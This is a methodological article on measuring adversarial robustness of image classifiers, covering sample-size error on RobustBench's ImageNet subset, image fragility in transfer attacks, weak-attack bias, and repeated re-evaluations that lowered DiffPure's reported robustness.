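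The share d is unknown in advance, but a pilot run can estimate it. In a pilot of 500 images, two models that differ on 12% of images will disagree on about 60, which is enough to tell 12% from 30%. The pilot also shows quickly whether a planned comparison is infeasible.

Calculations of this sort are still uncommon in machine learning. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, argued for them in language model evaluation, where researchers also compare models on a limited set of test questions and often get noisy results. The paper draws on experimental design to quantify how precisely an evaluation can answer a researcher's question. ImageNet evaluations have an advantage over many others because more images are always available, so only compute limits how many one can attack.

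### What 5,000 images cannot support

A sample of 5,000 has on average five images from each of the 1,000 classes. If a model withstands the attack on three of the five, the Wilson interval for that class runs from 23% to 88%. If every class had a true robust accuracy of 50%, the model would still fail on all five images in about 31 classes and on none in another 31, so a list of the most and least vulnerable classes would reflect only chance.

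A random tenth of the validation set is not guaranteed to include five images from each class. Each class has 50 images, and the chance that the sample misses all of them is about 0.5%, so around five classes should be missing. Stratified sampling, which draws from each class separately, would prevent this but leave the intervals as wide as before. Even on the full set, the standard error for a single class is 7 points if the claim extends to similar images outside the set.

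A subset of 5,000 images is also too small to establish the order of closely ranked models. In the model table that comes with RobustBench's software, the top two ImageNet entries score 59.68% and 59.56%, a difference of six images. Places 8 to 11 range from 56.16% to 55.82%, a spread of 17 images across four models. MixedNUTS, which combines an accurate network with a robust one, leads ConvNeXt-L by one image. If two models differ on 12% of the 5,000 images, one must lead by 48 images, almost one percentage point, for the difference to be significant under McNemar's test.

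Papers do draw conclusions from smaller leads. Singh and colleagues write that their best ConvNeXt-B outperforms a Swin-B from another laboratory. The robust accuracies are 56.28% and 56.16%, a difference of six images. This lead would be significant only if the two networks were both right or both wrong on all the remaining images, which is unlikely because their architectures and training recipes differ. The paper's larger results don't depend on such small margins. For example, its small model beats the best earlier model of similar size by 5.8 points, far more than sampling error could explain, however much the two models' errors overlap.

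### RobustBench's subset against a second evaluation

In theory, RobustBench's figures should usually lie within about 1.3 points of the values for the full set. Xie and colleagues ran AutoAttack at the same limit of 4/255 on 11 models from RobustBench's ImageNet leaderboard, which allows at least a rough test of this. A fair test needs a larger set of images and the same preprocessing, and it is uncertain whether their evaluation had either.

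The paper gives no image count for these results, but the decimals rule out 1,000 and 5,000 images. Accuracies on 1,000 images would have no second decimal. With 5,000, each image is worth 0.02 points, so every accuracy would end in an even digit, but the paper reports values such as 58.31% and 49.65%. Both 10,000 images and the full set would fit, though the clean accuracy of RaWideResNet-101-2 suggests the full set. Peng and colleagues report 73.44% on the full validation set, and Xie and colleagues found 73.45%. A random 10,000 images would come that close only about 3% of the time (arithmetic).

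The preprocessing may also have differed for some models. *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2023) reports clean accuracies of 78.1% and 77.1% on all 50,000 images for its adversarially trained ConvNeXt-L and ConvNeXt-B. Xie and colleagues report 77.48% and 76.38% for the models they attribute to that study. If Xie and colleagues used the full set, either the weights or the preprocessing must have differed.

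The table lists the 11 models in RobustBench's order. "CS" marks networks with a convolutional stem, a modified first stage that Singh and colleagues introduced for their ConvNeXt models and also used in their ViT-B. All figures are percentages, and each gap is calculated as the second evaluation's figure minus RobustBench's.

| Model | Clean, RobustBench | Clean, Xie and colleagues | Gap | Robust, RobustBench | Robust, Xie and colleagues | Gap |
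|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-L | 78.92 | 78.18 | −0.74 | 59.56 | 57.26 | −2.30 |
| MixedNUTS | 81.48 | 81.10 | −0.38 | 58.50 | 58.31 | −0.19 |
| ConvNeXt-L | 78.02 | 77.48 | −0.54 | 58.48 | 56.42 | −2.06 |
| ConvNeXt-L + CS | 77.00 | 76.79 | −0.21 | 57.70 | 55.86 | −1.84 |
| Swin-B | 76.16 | 76.22 | +0.06 | 56.16 | 54.30 | −1.86 |
| ConvNeXt-B + CS | 75.90 | 75.46 | −0.44 | 56.14 | 53.84 | −2.30 |
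| ConvNeXt-B | 76.02 | 76.38 | +0.36 | 55.82 | 54.04 | −1.78 |
| ViT-B + CS | 76.30 | 76.12 | −0.18 | 54.66 | 52.66 | −2.00 |
| ConvNeXt-S + CS | 74.10 | 73.37 | −0.73 | 52.42 | 49.65 | −2.77 |
| ConvNeXt-T + CS | 72.72 | 72.45 | −0.27 | 49.46 | 47.60 | −1.86 |
| RaWideResNet-101-2 | 73.44 | 73.45 | +0.01 | 48.94 | 48.96 | +0.02 |

Nine of the 11 models score between 1.8 and 2.8 points lower in the second evaluation. Their average gap is 2.1 points, about three times the 0.7-point standard error. Random sampling would produce a gap this large in fewer than one draw in 500 if the second evaluation used the full set, and in about one in 100 if it used its own random 10,000 images. The nine gaps are not independent evidence, because all of RobustBench's results share one draw.

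Three pairs of adjacent models swap places between RobustBench and the second evaluation. Swin-L leads MixedNUTS by 1.06 points on RobustBench and trails it by 1.05 in the second evaluation, so the most robust of the 11 models differs between the two. RaWideResNet-101-2 overtakes ConvNeXt-T + CS. In each of these swaps, one model lost about two points and the other almost none. The third swap, between the two versions of ConvNeXt-B, is the kind to expect from sampling error. The two versions are 16 images apart on RobustBench, and their order reverses in the second evaluation with a gap of 0.20 points. Singh and colleagues had described their version as better on the basis of those 16 images.

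A chance draw of easy images is a poor explanation for the two-point gaps. If RobustBench's images were unusually easy, models should also do unusually well on them without an attack. Liu and colleagues give clean accuracies on the full set for five robust models that also appear on RobustBench, and all five score 0.1 to 1.1 points lower on the 5,000 images. An easy draw should also have raised the score of RaWideResNet-101-2, but that score barely differs between the evaluations. However, RobustBench's two figures for this model are identical to those in the paper by Peng and colleagues, so they may not be a separate measurement.

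Preprocessing could account for part of the difference. Singh and colleagues tested their ConvNeXt-B on RobustBench's images at several resolutions. Increasing the resolution from 224 to 256 pixels raised robust accuracy from 56.1% to 57.3%, a change larger than the standard error of the whole subset, and reducing it to 192 lowered robust accuracy to 53.0%. Clean accuracy also changed, rising by 1.0 point at 256 pixels and falling by 1.8 at 192. In the second evaluation, the nine models lost only 0.3 points of clean accuracy on average, which is too little for a change of resolution that lowers robust accuracy by two points.

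A difference in the attack would fit this pattern better, since it would not affect clean accuracy. The robust accuracy of the same ConvNeXt-B falls by about 6 points for each additional 1/255 in the perturbation limit, so a discrepancy of a third of 1/255 would be enough. Neither source shows that this happened, and it would not explain why two models were unaffected. MixedNUTS may have a separate explanation, because Croce and colleagues aim to list the best known robust accuracy for each model, which can come from a stronger attack than AutoAttack.

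The cause is therefore still unknown, but the gap is large enough to matter when comparing a new model with a published figure. The standard error for 5,000 images is 0.7 points, and two evaluations of what should be the same models differ by three times that. Rerunning the older model with one's own code, on the same images as the new one, removes most of this uncertainty because a shift in the set-up then affects both models. It also provides the per-image results required for McNemar's test.

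## Why some images are easier to attack and how this changes results

The same attack can find an adversarial example for some images in a few steps and fail on others. These differences can change the result greatly when the sample is not random, though they don't increase the standard error of a random sample. Much of the evidence comes from Ozbulak and colleagues' study of source images, which recorded how often each image produced an adversarial example that transferred from one model to another.

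### A transfer experiment on 19,025 images

The study used seven undefended models: AlexNet, SqueezeNet, VGG-16, ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and two vision transformers, ViT-B and ViT-L. Their clean accuracies range from 56% for AlexNet to 82% for ViT-L. Each model served as the source of attacks on the other six, which makes 42 ordered pairs. The source images were the 19,025 that all seven models classified correctly.

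Ozbulak and colleagues ran three attacks on every image:

- PGD.
- CW, the attack of Carlini and Wagner, which looks for the smallest change in Euclidean distance that gives the wrong class a set lead over the others.
- MI-FGSM, a relative of PGD that carries over part of the direction of earlier steps, as momentum does. This tends to help the result transfer.

Ozbulak, Van Messem and colleagues (2021) reused the PGD and CW examples in *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet* and gave more of the settings. PGD ran for 50 steps with a perturbation limit of 38/255, more than nine times RobustBench's 4/255, because the researchers wanted many examples that transfer. They also checked the altered image against the target models after every step and stopped once it worked. These success rates are therefore higher than those of an ordinary transfer attack, in which the attacker submits only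 one finished image.

The three attacks produced 825,005 transferring adversarial examples, which works out to about 34% of the 2.4 million possible combinations of image, pair of models and attack. PGD produced 173,549 of them and CW 115,695, which would leave about 536,000 for MI-FGSM. An image's total number of transfers therefore depends mostly on how often its MI-FGSM examples transfer.

The number of transfers varied widely between images. Ozbulak and colleagues found that images with many transfers also needed smaller changes, measured either by Euclidean distance or by the largest change to a pixel value. This affects papers that report the average size of successful perturbations, because a weak attack may succeed only on the easiest images, which need little change. Its average can then look better than that of a stronger attack that also breaks difficult images.

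A test without any attack gave a similar result. Ordinary noise or a change of contrast made at least one of the seven models misclassify 9,615 of the images, or 51%. The researchers called these images fragile. One error among seven models is an easy criterion to meet, especially as AlexNet and SqueezeNet classify fewer than 60% of validation images correctly. Still, the result means that some apparent transfers may have little to do with the direction of the attack's perturbation. Adding random noise of the same size as the perturbation to the same images would show how many, and it takes only one forward pass per image and target model.

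### Predicting fragility from the model's own probabilities

Counting transfers takes a large experiment, so Ozbulak and colleagues looked for a measure that needs only the model's output on the unaltered image. Their predictor, Q, is the second-largest class probability divided by the largest. If a model gives 90% to one class and 5% to the next, Q is 0.06. If it gives 45% and 40%, Q is 0.89 and the image is probably fragile.

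The reason Q should work follows from the way a classifier computes probabilities. It turns the class scores z into probabilities with the softmax function, which makes each probability proportional to the exponential of its score. The common denominator cancels in the ratio:

```
Q = p₂ / p₁ = exp(z₂ − z₁)        so        z₁ − z₂ = −ln Q
```

Q therefore measures the lead of the top class, which an attack has to eliminate. If the scores changed in a straight line as the pixels changed, the smallest sufficient ℓ∞ perturbation would be

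```
ε needed  ≈  (z₁ − z₂) / ‖∇ₓ(z₁ − z₂)‖₁
```

The denominator adds up how strongly each pixel value affects the lead. Q gives only the numerator, so two images with the same Q can differ in how much change an attack needs. A transfer attack adds uncertainty, because the direction that works best on the source model may not work well on the target.

Ozbulak and colleagues compared Q with three other measures of error: one minus the largest probability, the mean squared error and the Wasserstein distance between the predicted probabilities and the correct label. They tested how each was related to the number of transfers and the size of the perturbation. Less confident predictions correlated with more transfers and smaller perturbations, and they concluded that such measures are a "decent baseline indicator" of fragility.

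Q can distinguish images that have the same largest probability. Suppose a model gives the top class 50% for two images. The next class has 45% for the first image, but no more than 2% for the second, where the remaining probability is spread over hundreds of classes. One minus the largest probability is 0.5 for both, but Q is 0.9 for the first and at most 0.04 for the second. Rescaling all of a model's scores by a constant keeps the images in the same order but changes their Q values, so a fixed cutoff such as Q > 0.5 doesn't mean the same thing for every model.

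Predicting whether an attack on one image will transfer is harder than finding a group of images with a high average transfer rate. *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?* (2021) found that very few source points had an average transfer rate of 80% or more, and concluded that the transfer of an individual adversarial example is difficult to predict. A group of images with high Q can still have a much higher transfer rate than a group with low Q, even if attacks on many high-Q images rarely transfer and attacks on many low-Q images often do.

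### How much of the spread between samples is chance

To see how much the choice of images matters, Ozbulak and colleagues drew 1,000 of their source images at random, repeated this 10,000 times, and calculated the transfer success for each draw. They reported differences of up to 12.5 percentage points. For one pair of models, PGD's success rate averaged 34.2% and ranged from 28.1% to 40.4%.

Most of this spread is what random sampling produces anyway. At 34.2%, the standard error for 1,000 of 19,025 images is 1.46 points. Among 10,000 draws from a bell curve, the highest and the lowest lie on average about 3.85 standard errors from the mean, so the expected range is

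```
2 × 3.85 × 1.46 = 11.2 points
```

The actual range was 12.3 points, and chance alone would produce a range at least that wide about 8% of the time (arithmetic). The 12.5-point figure is also the gap between the highest and lowest results from 10,000 samples, whereas a study normally draws one. About 95% of single samples would give a result between 31.3% and 37.1%.

Large differences between images do not widen the range further when each result is either 1 or 0. A randomly drawn image gives a success with probability p = 34.2% whether every image has the same 34.2% chance of yielding a transfer or the attack always works on 34.2% of the images and never on the others. The variance is p(1 − p) in both cases, so the formula already covers the most extreme differences in fragility.

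The other two attacks don't fit this calculation. The table shows the results for the same pair of models, in percentages and percentage points.

| Attack | Lowest draw | Highest draw | Range | Expected range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 28.1 | 40.4 | 12.3 | about 11 |
| CW | 6.1 | 18.2 | 12.1 | about 8 |
| MI-FGSM | 89.5 | 98.4 | 8.9 | about 5.5 |

For CW and MI-FGSM, the extremes lie about six standard errors on either side of the midpoint, and 10,000 random draws should produce nothing close to that. The draws may have been smaller or less random than described, something may have changed the results of many images in a draw together, or the published figures may contain an error. Smaller draws would also have widened the PGD range if all three attacks were tested on the same draws. Because this excess width is unexplained, it is weak evidence that random subsets are less reliable than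 the formula implies.

The largest range between draws in the study was 13.6 points, for PGD from AlexNet to SqueezeNet, which is wider than the reported 12.5. Even at a success rate of 50%, where sampling error is greatest, the expected range is 11.9 points, and a range of 13.6 or more would occur about 2% of the time. With 42 pairs of models for each attack, an occasional range of this size is not surprising.

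### What happens when the selection is not random

Selecting images by fragility has a much larger effect. PGD transfer averaged 88.2% on the most fragile tenth of the images and 1.7% on the least fragile tenth. A researcher could present the same attack as highly effective or nearly useless by using only one of these groups.

Milder selection also changes the measured success rate. Suppose an attack succeeds on 88% of the most fragile tenth of images and on 28% of the rest, which gives 34% overall. If those fragile images make up 20% of a subset instead of 10%, the measured rate rises to 40% (0.2 × 88 + 0.8 × 28). That is close to the most extreme of the 10,000 random draws for PGD above. A larger random sample would bring the estimate closer to 34%, but a larger sample with the same imbalance would still give about 40%, with a misleadingly small standard error.

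Such an imbalance can arise by accident. A team might reuse images on which an earlier attack worked well or take all its images from a few classes. Keeping only the images that every model classifies correctly probably shifts the selection the other way, towards images on which models are confident.

Ozbulak and colleagues left open whether adversarial examples made from fragile images also get past defences more easily. Pestana, Liu and colleagues (2020) had already found large differences of this kind in *Defense-friendly Images in Adversarial Attacks*. They downloaded about a million photographs from Flickr and kept the 434,337 that three classifiers all labelled correctly. They used these to build a set of more than 15,000 images that are hard to attack, which they called robust images. They then tested two defences that alter an image before it reaches the classifier: BaRT, which applies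 a random series of transformations, and ResUpNet, which is meant to repair the brightness channel.

The table shows the accuracy (in percent) of a ResNet-50 under PGD on a robust and a non-robust set. On a pixel scale from 0 to 1, a perturbation limit of 0.01 is about 2.6/255, and 0.04 is about 10/255.

| Images | Perturbation limit | No defence | BaRT | ResUpNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-robust | 0.01 | 0 | 5.9 | 28.0 |
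| Robust | 0.01 | 99.8 | 93.9 | 86.0 |
| Non-robust | 0.04 | 0 | 2.0 | 6.0 |
| Robust | 0.04 | 17.5 | 34.9 | 79.2 |

At the smaller limit, the choice of images reverses the ranking. ResUpNet is the best option on the non-robust images and the worst on the robust ones, where both defences are worse than no defence. At the larger limit, ResUpNet adds 62 points on the robust images and only 6 on the others, so a paper that tested it on many robust images could make it look like a strong defence.

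Pestana and colleagues chose the robust images because they resist attack, which partly explains why networks without a defence are so accurate on them. The results for networks that were not used to choose the images are more informative. At a limit of 0.01, MobileNet, ShuffleNet and MNASNet without a defence kept between 41% and 58% accuracy on the robust images and 0% on the others. The images' resistance to attack therefore carried over partly to other architectures.

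The non-robust set may have contained only 64 images. Pestana and colleagues report seven clean accuracies for it without a defence, and all of them are multiples of 1/64, after rounding. With so few images, sampling error could explain ResUpNet's 6-point gain on that set, but not the difference between 28% and 86%.

### Removing the easiest and hardest images

As a remedy, Ozbulak and colleagues proposed leaving out the images with the lowest and highest Q. When they repeated the draws from only the middle half of the images ranked by Q, the range of PGD transfer success fell to 7.6 points.

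This improvement is hard to explain, because random sampling predicts a range of about 11 points for the middle half too. Removing the extremes would substantially reduce sampling error only if it moved the average close to 0% or 100%, or if each draw included much of the smaller set, and neither applies here. With 10,000 draws, the range should be well over 7.6 points, so the published range is too narrow for simple random sampling, just as the CW and MI-FGSM ranges are too wide.

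Even if the narrower range were reliable, it would describe the attack's performance only on images of medium fragility, not on the half that the filter removed. The made-up success rates below show how removing those images can reverse a comparison of two attacks.

| Images, by fragility | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Most fragile quarter | 90% | 60% |
| Second quarter | 40% | 40% |
| Third quarter | 10% | 20% |
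| Hardest quarter | 0% | 8% |
| **All images** | **35%** | **32%** |
| **Middle half only** | **25%** | **30%** |

Attack A is stronger on the whole set, but B appears stronger after filtering. Filtering would also remove much of the measured benefit of a defence that mainly protects fragile images. Because Q depends on the model, filtering separately for each model gives each one a different test set, while filtering by one model's Q may leave in many images that are extreme for another.

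Filtering is reasonable if the research question concerns images of medium fragility. A calculation of robust accuracy on the full set has to include the images that filtering would remove. Q is more useful for making sure that a sample includes every level of fragility in the right proportion.

### Mistakes between similar classes

Some images are easier to attack partly because of ImageNet's labels. The 1,000 classes include more than a hundred kinds of dog, and a small change to an image may be enough to switch the model's prediction from one breed to another. An untargeted attack succeeds if the model predicts any wrong class, so mistaking one kind of terrier for another counts as much as mistaking a terrier for a teapot.

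In their follow-up study, Ozbulak and colleagues examined the wrong predictions for the 289,244 PGD and CW examples that transferred. In 71.1% of cases, the target model predicted a class it had ranked second to fifth for the unaltered image. If every wrong class were equally likely, this would happen 0.4% of the time. The paper's text gives the count as 215,717, which would be 74.6%, but this is probably a misprint for 205,717, which matches 71.1%.

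The researchers also used WordNet, the hierarchy of words from which ImageNet takes its classes, to see how many mistakes stayed within a group of related classes. The table shows some of their results. The number of transfers per image and the share expected by chance are calculated from their counts.

| Group | Classes | Transfers per source image | Mistakes within the group | Expected if all wrong classes were equally likely |
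|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canines | 130 | 21.3 | 84.6% | 12.9% |
| Birds | 59 | 11.6 | 71.4% | 5.8% |
| Wheeled vehicles | 43 | 10.6 | 58.6% | 4.2% |
| Felines | 13 | 12.2 | 51.3% | 1.2% |
| Electronic equipment | 13 | 17.5 | 12.6% | 1.2% |
| All images | 1,000 | 15.2 | n/a | n/a |

Canine images yielded almost twice as many transfers per image as bird images. Nearly all of this difference comes from canines being misclassified as other canines. If we count only mistakes where the predicted class is outside the image's group, the rate works out to about 3.3 transfers per image for both canines and birds. A subset with too many dogs would therefore make an untargeted attack look stronger, but would have much less effect on a measure that ignores mistakes between breeds.

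Similarity between classes explains only part of why some images are fragile. Electronic equipment has as many classes as felines and more transfers per image, yet few of the mistakes on its images stay within the group. WordNet groups objects by meaning, so two devices in the same group may look nothing alike. The percentage of mistakes that stay within a group also depends on the group's size, since a mistake has more chances to stay within a group of 130 classes than within one of 13.

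Ozbulak and colleagues argue that many of these apparent successes are plausible misclassifications, and they question whether confusing two brown dogs should count as much as misreading a road sign. The answer depends on how the model is used. Predicting the wrong breed is a failure in a system that has to identify breeds, but harmless in one that only has to detect animals. Robust accuracy, as usually defined, counts any wrong class as an error, so a study that ignores mistakes between related classes is measuring something else and needs to report that figure separately from robust accuracy.

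The stopping rule also affects the percentages. Each run ended as soon as the image fooled the model, and the first wrong class it reached was likely to be close to the original. More steps might have moved some images further away. The 84.6% for canines therefore describes where these attacks ended, and does not rule out that the other dog images could have been classified as cats or cars within the same perturbation limit.

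### The choice of target class

In a targeted attack, the attacker chooses a wrong class in advance and succeeds only if the model predicts that class. Su and colleagues attacked each image in three ways: towards a random class, towards the class with the lowest predicted probability, and without a target. A random target is usually unrelated to the image. For a photograph of a dog, about 87% of the possible wrong classes are not canines.

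How much the target matters depends on the attack. FGSM, which takes a single step along the sign of the gradient, reached a random target in fewer than 3% of cases at every setting Su and colleagues tried. Larger steps lowered that rate further, although they helped when any wrong class counted. An iterative version of FGSM did very well on all 18 models with only ten steps, and CW reached its target almost every time at its standard setting. A strong white-box attack can therefore reach most classes on undefended models, so one can infer little from its success rate about how similar the target is to the original.

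Targeted attacks transfer poorly because a direction that leads to a particular class on the source model often doesn't lead to that class on the target model. In *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?*, the mean rate of targeted transfer was 2%, and no source point exceeded 60%. Estimating such low rates precisely requires larger samples. With 1,000 images, a true rate of 2% gives about 20 successes and a standard error of 0.44 percentage points, more than a fifth of the rate. Choosing target classes at random adds more variation, so two attacks can be compared image by image only if both use the same target for each image.

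## Why more images do not correct for a weak attack

A weak attack misses some adversarial examples and therefore overstates robustness. When images are drawn at random, the overstatement is the same on average whether a study attacks 100 images or all 50,000.

### What a confidence interval leaves out

Let sᵢ be 1 if image i survives the attack and 0 if it does not. Let rᵢ be 1 only if no adversarial example for that image exists within the perturbation limit. An image without adversarial examples survives every attack, so sᵢ is never smaller than rᵢ. The two parts of the measurement error are then:

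```
measured RA − true RA

  =  mean of s over the sample − mean of s over the full set     (sampling error)

  +  mean of (s − r) over the full set                           (weak-attack bias)
```

Weak-attack bias is the share of all images that have an adversarial example but for which the attack fails to find one. This share does not depend on the sample size, so attacking more images reduces only the sampling error.

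A confidence interval accounts for how much results on the sample may differ from results on the full set under the same attack, but not for adversarial examples that only a better attack would find.

The size of the bias varies between models. Xie and colleagues tested the 11 ImageNet models discussed earlier with 100 steps of PGD on the cross-entropy loss, and then with AutoAttack. Robust accuracy was 2.0 to 3.6 points lower under AutoAttack than under PGD for ten of the models, and 9.2 points lower for MixedNUTS, which combines two networks.

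| Model | PGD, cross-entropy | AutoAttack | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-L | 58.42 | 56.42 | 2.00 |
| Swin-L | 59.47 | 57.26 | 2.21 |
| ConvNeXt-T + CS | 51.20 | 47.60 | 3.60 |
| MixedNUTS | 67.55 | 58.31 | 9.24 |

These differences are lower bounds on the bias of PGD, because AutoAttack also misses some adversarial examples. Another combination of attacks in the same paper lowers the accuracy of Swin-L to 57.20% and that of MixedNUTS to 58.22%.

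The next table gives the chance that a 95% confidence interval from the PGD results would contain the AutoAttack value (calculated, for random samples).

| Images | Swin-L | MixedNUTS |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 93% | 49% |
| 1,000 | 70% | less than 0.01% |
| 5,000 | 11% | practically zero |

With 100 images, the interval around the PGD value for Swin-L is so wide that it usually contains the AutoAttack value. Adding images narrows the interval, so a larger study is more likely to exclude the AutoAttack value, which is the better estimate.

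Testing two models on the same images doesn't correct for a weak attack either, unless the attack is equally weak on both. Under PGD, MixedNUTS leads Swin-L by 8.1 points, which would be highly significant in a paired comparison on 5,000 images, but under AutoAttack the lead is 1.05 points. ConvNeXt-T + CS narrowly beats RaWideResNet-101-2 under PGD but trails it by 1.4 points under AutoAttack.

An attack can be made stronger without more steps, and on MixedNUTS the choice of loss mattered far more than the number of steps. PGD with a different loss left 59.20% accuracy after the same 100 steps, which closes most of the gap to AutoAttack. APGD, which adjusts the step size, left 67.24% with the original cross-entropy loss, hardly better than plain PGD.

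### Spending 500,000 attack steps

Suppose a laboratory can afford 500,000 attack steps for one model. It can run PGD for 100 steps on 5,000 images. If AutoAttack takes 4,900 steps per image, the figure that Xie and colleagues use, the same budget covers about 102 images. The total error of each plan, as a root mean square over many random samples, combines the two parts:

```
total error = √( bias² + standard error² )
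```

The table treats the AutoAttack value as the truth, so it is slightly generous to AutoAttack. All errors are in percentage points (arithmetic).

| Model | Plan | Bias | Standard error | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swin-L | PGD, 5,000 images | 2.2 | 0.7 | 2.3 |
| Swin-L | AutoAttack, 102 images | 0 | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| MixedNUTS | PGD, 5,000 images | 9.2 | 0.7 | 9.3 |
| MixedNUTS | AutoAttack, 102 images | 0 | 4.9 | 4.9 |

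PGD on many images is the better plan for Swin-L, and AutoAttack on few images is better for MixedNUTS. This conclusion doesn't depend on the figure of 4,900, which is not an exact count of gradient steps. In Xie and colleagues' timings for Swin-B, PGD took 766 seconds and AutoAttack 22,328, about 29 times as long. At that ratio, AutoAttack could evaluate about 170 images, with a standard error of 3.8 points, and the better plan for each model would be the same.

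The bias at which the two plans are equally good follows from setting their errors equal. If B is the budget, k₁ and k₂ are the steps per image of the weak and the strong attack, and v = p(1 − p) is the variance of one image's score (about 0.24 for both models), then

```
b² + v·k₁ / B  =  v·k₂ / B        so        b = √( v·(k₂ − k₁) / B )
```

For 500,000 steps, this gives a break-even bias of 4.8 points. If the weak attack's bias is smaller, the budget is better spent on more images. With ten times the budget, the break-even bias falls to 1.5 points. PGD could then attack all 50,000 images and AutoAttack only about 1,020, but AutoAttack would have the smaller total error on all 11 models because PGD's bias is at least 2.0 points on each. The case for a stronger attack therefore improves as the budget grows.

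A laboratory cannot know the bias before running the stronger attack, but a small pilot can reveal a large one. If it runs both attacks on the same 100 random images, it should find about nine on which only AutoAttack succeeds against MixedNUTS, where the bias is nine points, and it would almost never find none. For Swin-L it should find about two, and about one pilot in ten would find none and so miss the two-point bias (arithmetic).

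### DiffPure

AutoAttack served as the reference in these calculations, which is reasonable for adversarially trained networks. For defences that process the image before classifying it, AutoAttack itself can have a large bias. The best-documented case is DiffPure, which Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, proposed as an alternative to adversarial training. It leaves the classifier as it is and cleans every image first:

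1. It adds random noise to the image, enough to drown a small adversarial perturbation but not the object in the photograph.
2. A diffusion model, a network trained to turn noise back into images, removes the noise in many small steps.
3. An ordinary classifier labels the cleaned image.

The noisy image in the first step is

```
x(t*) = √α(t*) · x  +  √( 1 − α(t*) ) · ε
```

where ε is Gaussian noise and α falls from 1 towards 0 as the noise time t* rises. Nie and colleagues used t* = 0.15 on ImageNet. They removed the noise in steps of 0.001, so each image needs about 150 denoising steps.

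This makes gradients slow to compute and memory-intensive. On a V100 graphics card, classifying one ImageNet photograph took 0.06 seconds without DiffPure and 17 seconds with it. An ordinary backward pass also has to keep the intermediate results of every denoising step, so its memory use grows in proportion to the number of steps. Because the noise is different each time, the gradient from a single run partly reflects that run's noise, so an attacker has to average over many runs, which is called expectation over transformation (EOT). With 20 runs, one attack step needs about 3,000 denoising steps, plus the backward passes. At 17 seconds per run, the forward passes of a 100-step attack on one image would take about 9.5 hours if made one after another (100 × 20 × 17 seconds).

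Nie and colleagues used the adjoint method to avoid the memory problem. It computes the gradient by solving a second differential equation backward through the denoising process, so it doesn't have to store the intermediate results. The gradient is accurate only if the solver's numerical errors stay small.

"Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification" evaluated the robustness of its defence, DiffPure, on 512 randomly drawn test images per dataset. It ran both the standard version of AutoAttack and the version for randomised defences, which uses two APGD attacks with EOT, and reported the lower of the two robust accuracies. On CIFAR-10, DiffPure scored 70.64%, compared with 65.24% for the best adversarially trained network of the same architecture without extra data. On ImageNet, with a ResNet-50, it scored 40.93%, compared with 37.89%.

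#### The case for 512 images

To justify the subset, Nie and colleagues ran AutoAttack on older models and compared the results with RobustBench. They reported that the results differed by less than 1.5 points for most models and that the models kept their relative order. Of the 25 comparisons they list, 16 are within 1.5 points. On ImageNet, two of the four differ by more than that, and all four models score higher on the subset, by 0.7 to 2.9 points. Three pairs of CIFAR-10 models with the same architecture and perturbation limit swap places in the ranking.

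None of this is surprising with 512 images, for which the standard error is about 2.1 points. The check gives no reason to think the subset was unusual, but it doesn't make the estimate more precise. The RobustBench figures for ImageNet themselves come from 5,000 images.

Sampling error alone makes the ImageNet gain uncertain. For robust accuracies of 40.93% and 37.89% on 512 images each, the unpaired standard error of the difference is

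```
√( 0.409 × 0.591 / 512  +  0.379 × 0.621 / 512 )  =  3.1 points
```

The gain of 3.0 points is about one standard error. Both defences faced the same images, so a paired comparison could be more precise, but the paper gives only totals. The lead of about 16 images would be significant only if the two defences had different results on at most about 63 of the 512 images, or 12%. A purifier and an adversarially trained network work very differently, so their results may well differ on more.

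Nie and colleagues were right to compare both defences on the subset. The network that scored 37.89% there has 34.96% on RobustBench, and using the RobustBench figure would have nearly doubled the apparent gain.

The comparison with RobustBench could not test the attack on DiffPure. All the older models were networks whose gradients are cheap to compute by ordinary backpropagation, whereas the attack on DiffPure depended on the adjoint method. Nie and colleagues did examine that attack in other ways:

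- Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 stopped falling once they averaged over five runs, and they used 20.
- Solver steps ten times smaller hardly changed the result.
- On a simple Gaussian example with a known gradient, the adjoint method came close to the correct value when the steps were small.
- Square Attack, which uses no gradients, was weaker than AutoAttack. It left 85.42% on CIFAR-10 and 62.88% on ImageNet, so the gradients seemed to be useful.

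None of these checks compared the adjoint gradient of the actual defence with a gradient computed in a different way.

#### The re-evaluations

Lee and Kim (2023) made that comparison in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*. A diffusion model can remove the same amount of noise in fewer, larger steps, so they used a shortened version of the defence that fitted into memory. Their attack computed gradients by ordinary backpropagation through this version, and they then tested the altered images on the defence itself. With 200 PGD steps and 20 runs per step, the robust accuracy of DiffPure on CIFAR-10 was 46.84%, compared with 74.38% under an attack that used adjoint gradients.

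The original evaluation and the re-evaluation both used 512 images. The re-evaluation's better attack lowered the published accuracy by 24 points, about 11 times the standard error for a sample of that size.

Poor gradients were only part of the problem. When Lee and Kim gave AutoAttack the same improved gradients, accuracy under attack was still 63.60%, almost 17 points higher than under PGD. Later that year, *DiffAttack* (2023) attributed AutoAttack's failure on these defences to their randomness, their memory use and gradients that vanish or explode over the long chain of steps.

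Later evaluations agree that the original figure was too high but differ in how far they lower it. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) used PGD with only 20 steps. With one run per step, DiffPure's robust accuracy was 69.04%, close to the original claim. Averaging over ten runs reduced it to 55.96%. *ADBM* (2024) used gradient checkpointing, which stores some intermediate results and recomputes the rest during the backward pass, taking more time but yielding the full gradient. It obtained 45.83%, according to *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025).

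| Evaluation of DiffPure on CIFAR-10 | Attack | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues, 2022 | AutoAttack, adjoint gradients | 70.64 |
| Lee and Kim, 2023 | AutoAttack, shortened defence | 63.60 |
| Lee and Kim, 2023 | PGD, 200 steps, 20 runs per step, shortened defence | 46.84 |
| Liu and colleagues, 2024 | PGD, 20 steps, 1 run per step | 69.04 |
| Liu and colleagues, 2024 | PGD, 20 steps, 10 runs per step | 55.96 |
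| *ADBM*, 2024 | PGD with EOT, full gradients | 45.83 |

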